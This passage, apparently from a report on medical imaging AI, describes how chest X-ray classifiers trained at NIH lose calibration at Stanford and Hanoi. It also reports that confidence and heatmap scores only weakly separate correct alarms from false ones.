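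As with the ink, the scores changed more than their order did at the new hospitals. Both networks still ranked images fairly well, but the cut-offs chosen at NIH often failed. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of lung oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) at NIH but 0.8%, or one case in 121, at Stanford, although its AUROC for oedema there was above 82%.

The researchers then tested whether confidence or heatmaps could distinguish correct alarms from false ones. They measured confidence as the distance between an image's logit and the cut-off. They scored each heatmap by dividing the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 80% of the highlighting falls on a chest that fills half of the image, the score is 1.6.

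The convolutional network's confidence separated correct alarms from false ones with an AUROC of 61% to 69%, depending on the hospital. The heatmap score was no better than chance at NIH and Stanford, and reached 62% in Hanoi. These heatmaps had passed a randomisation test, so they depended on what the network had learned. But the score measures only whether the highlighting is on the chest, and a radiologist might notice more.

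Low confidence was only a weak sign that an alarm was false. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Among the half with the highest confidence, 42.1% were still false, so referring the other half to a clinician would have left many errors uncorrected. Among the half with the best heatmap scores, 50.3% were false.

Combining the confidence and highlighting scores didn't help either. At NIH, among alarms with similar confidence, those with more highlighting on the chest were slightly more likely to be false, so the combined score treated such highlighting as a sign of a false alarm. In Hanoi, such highlighting was a sign that the alarm was correct, and the combined score detected errors less well than confidence measures alone.
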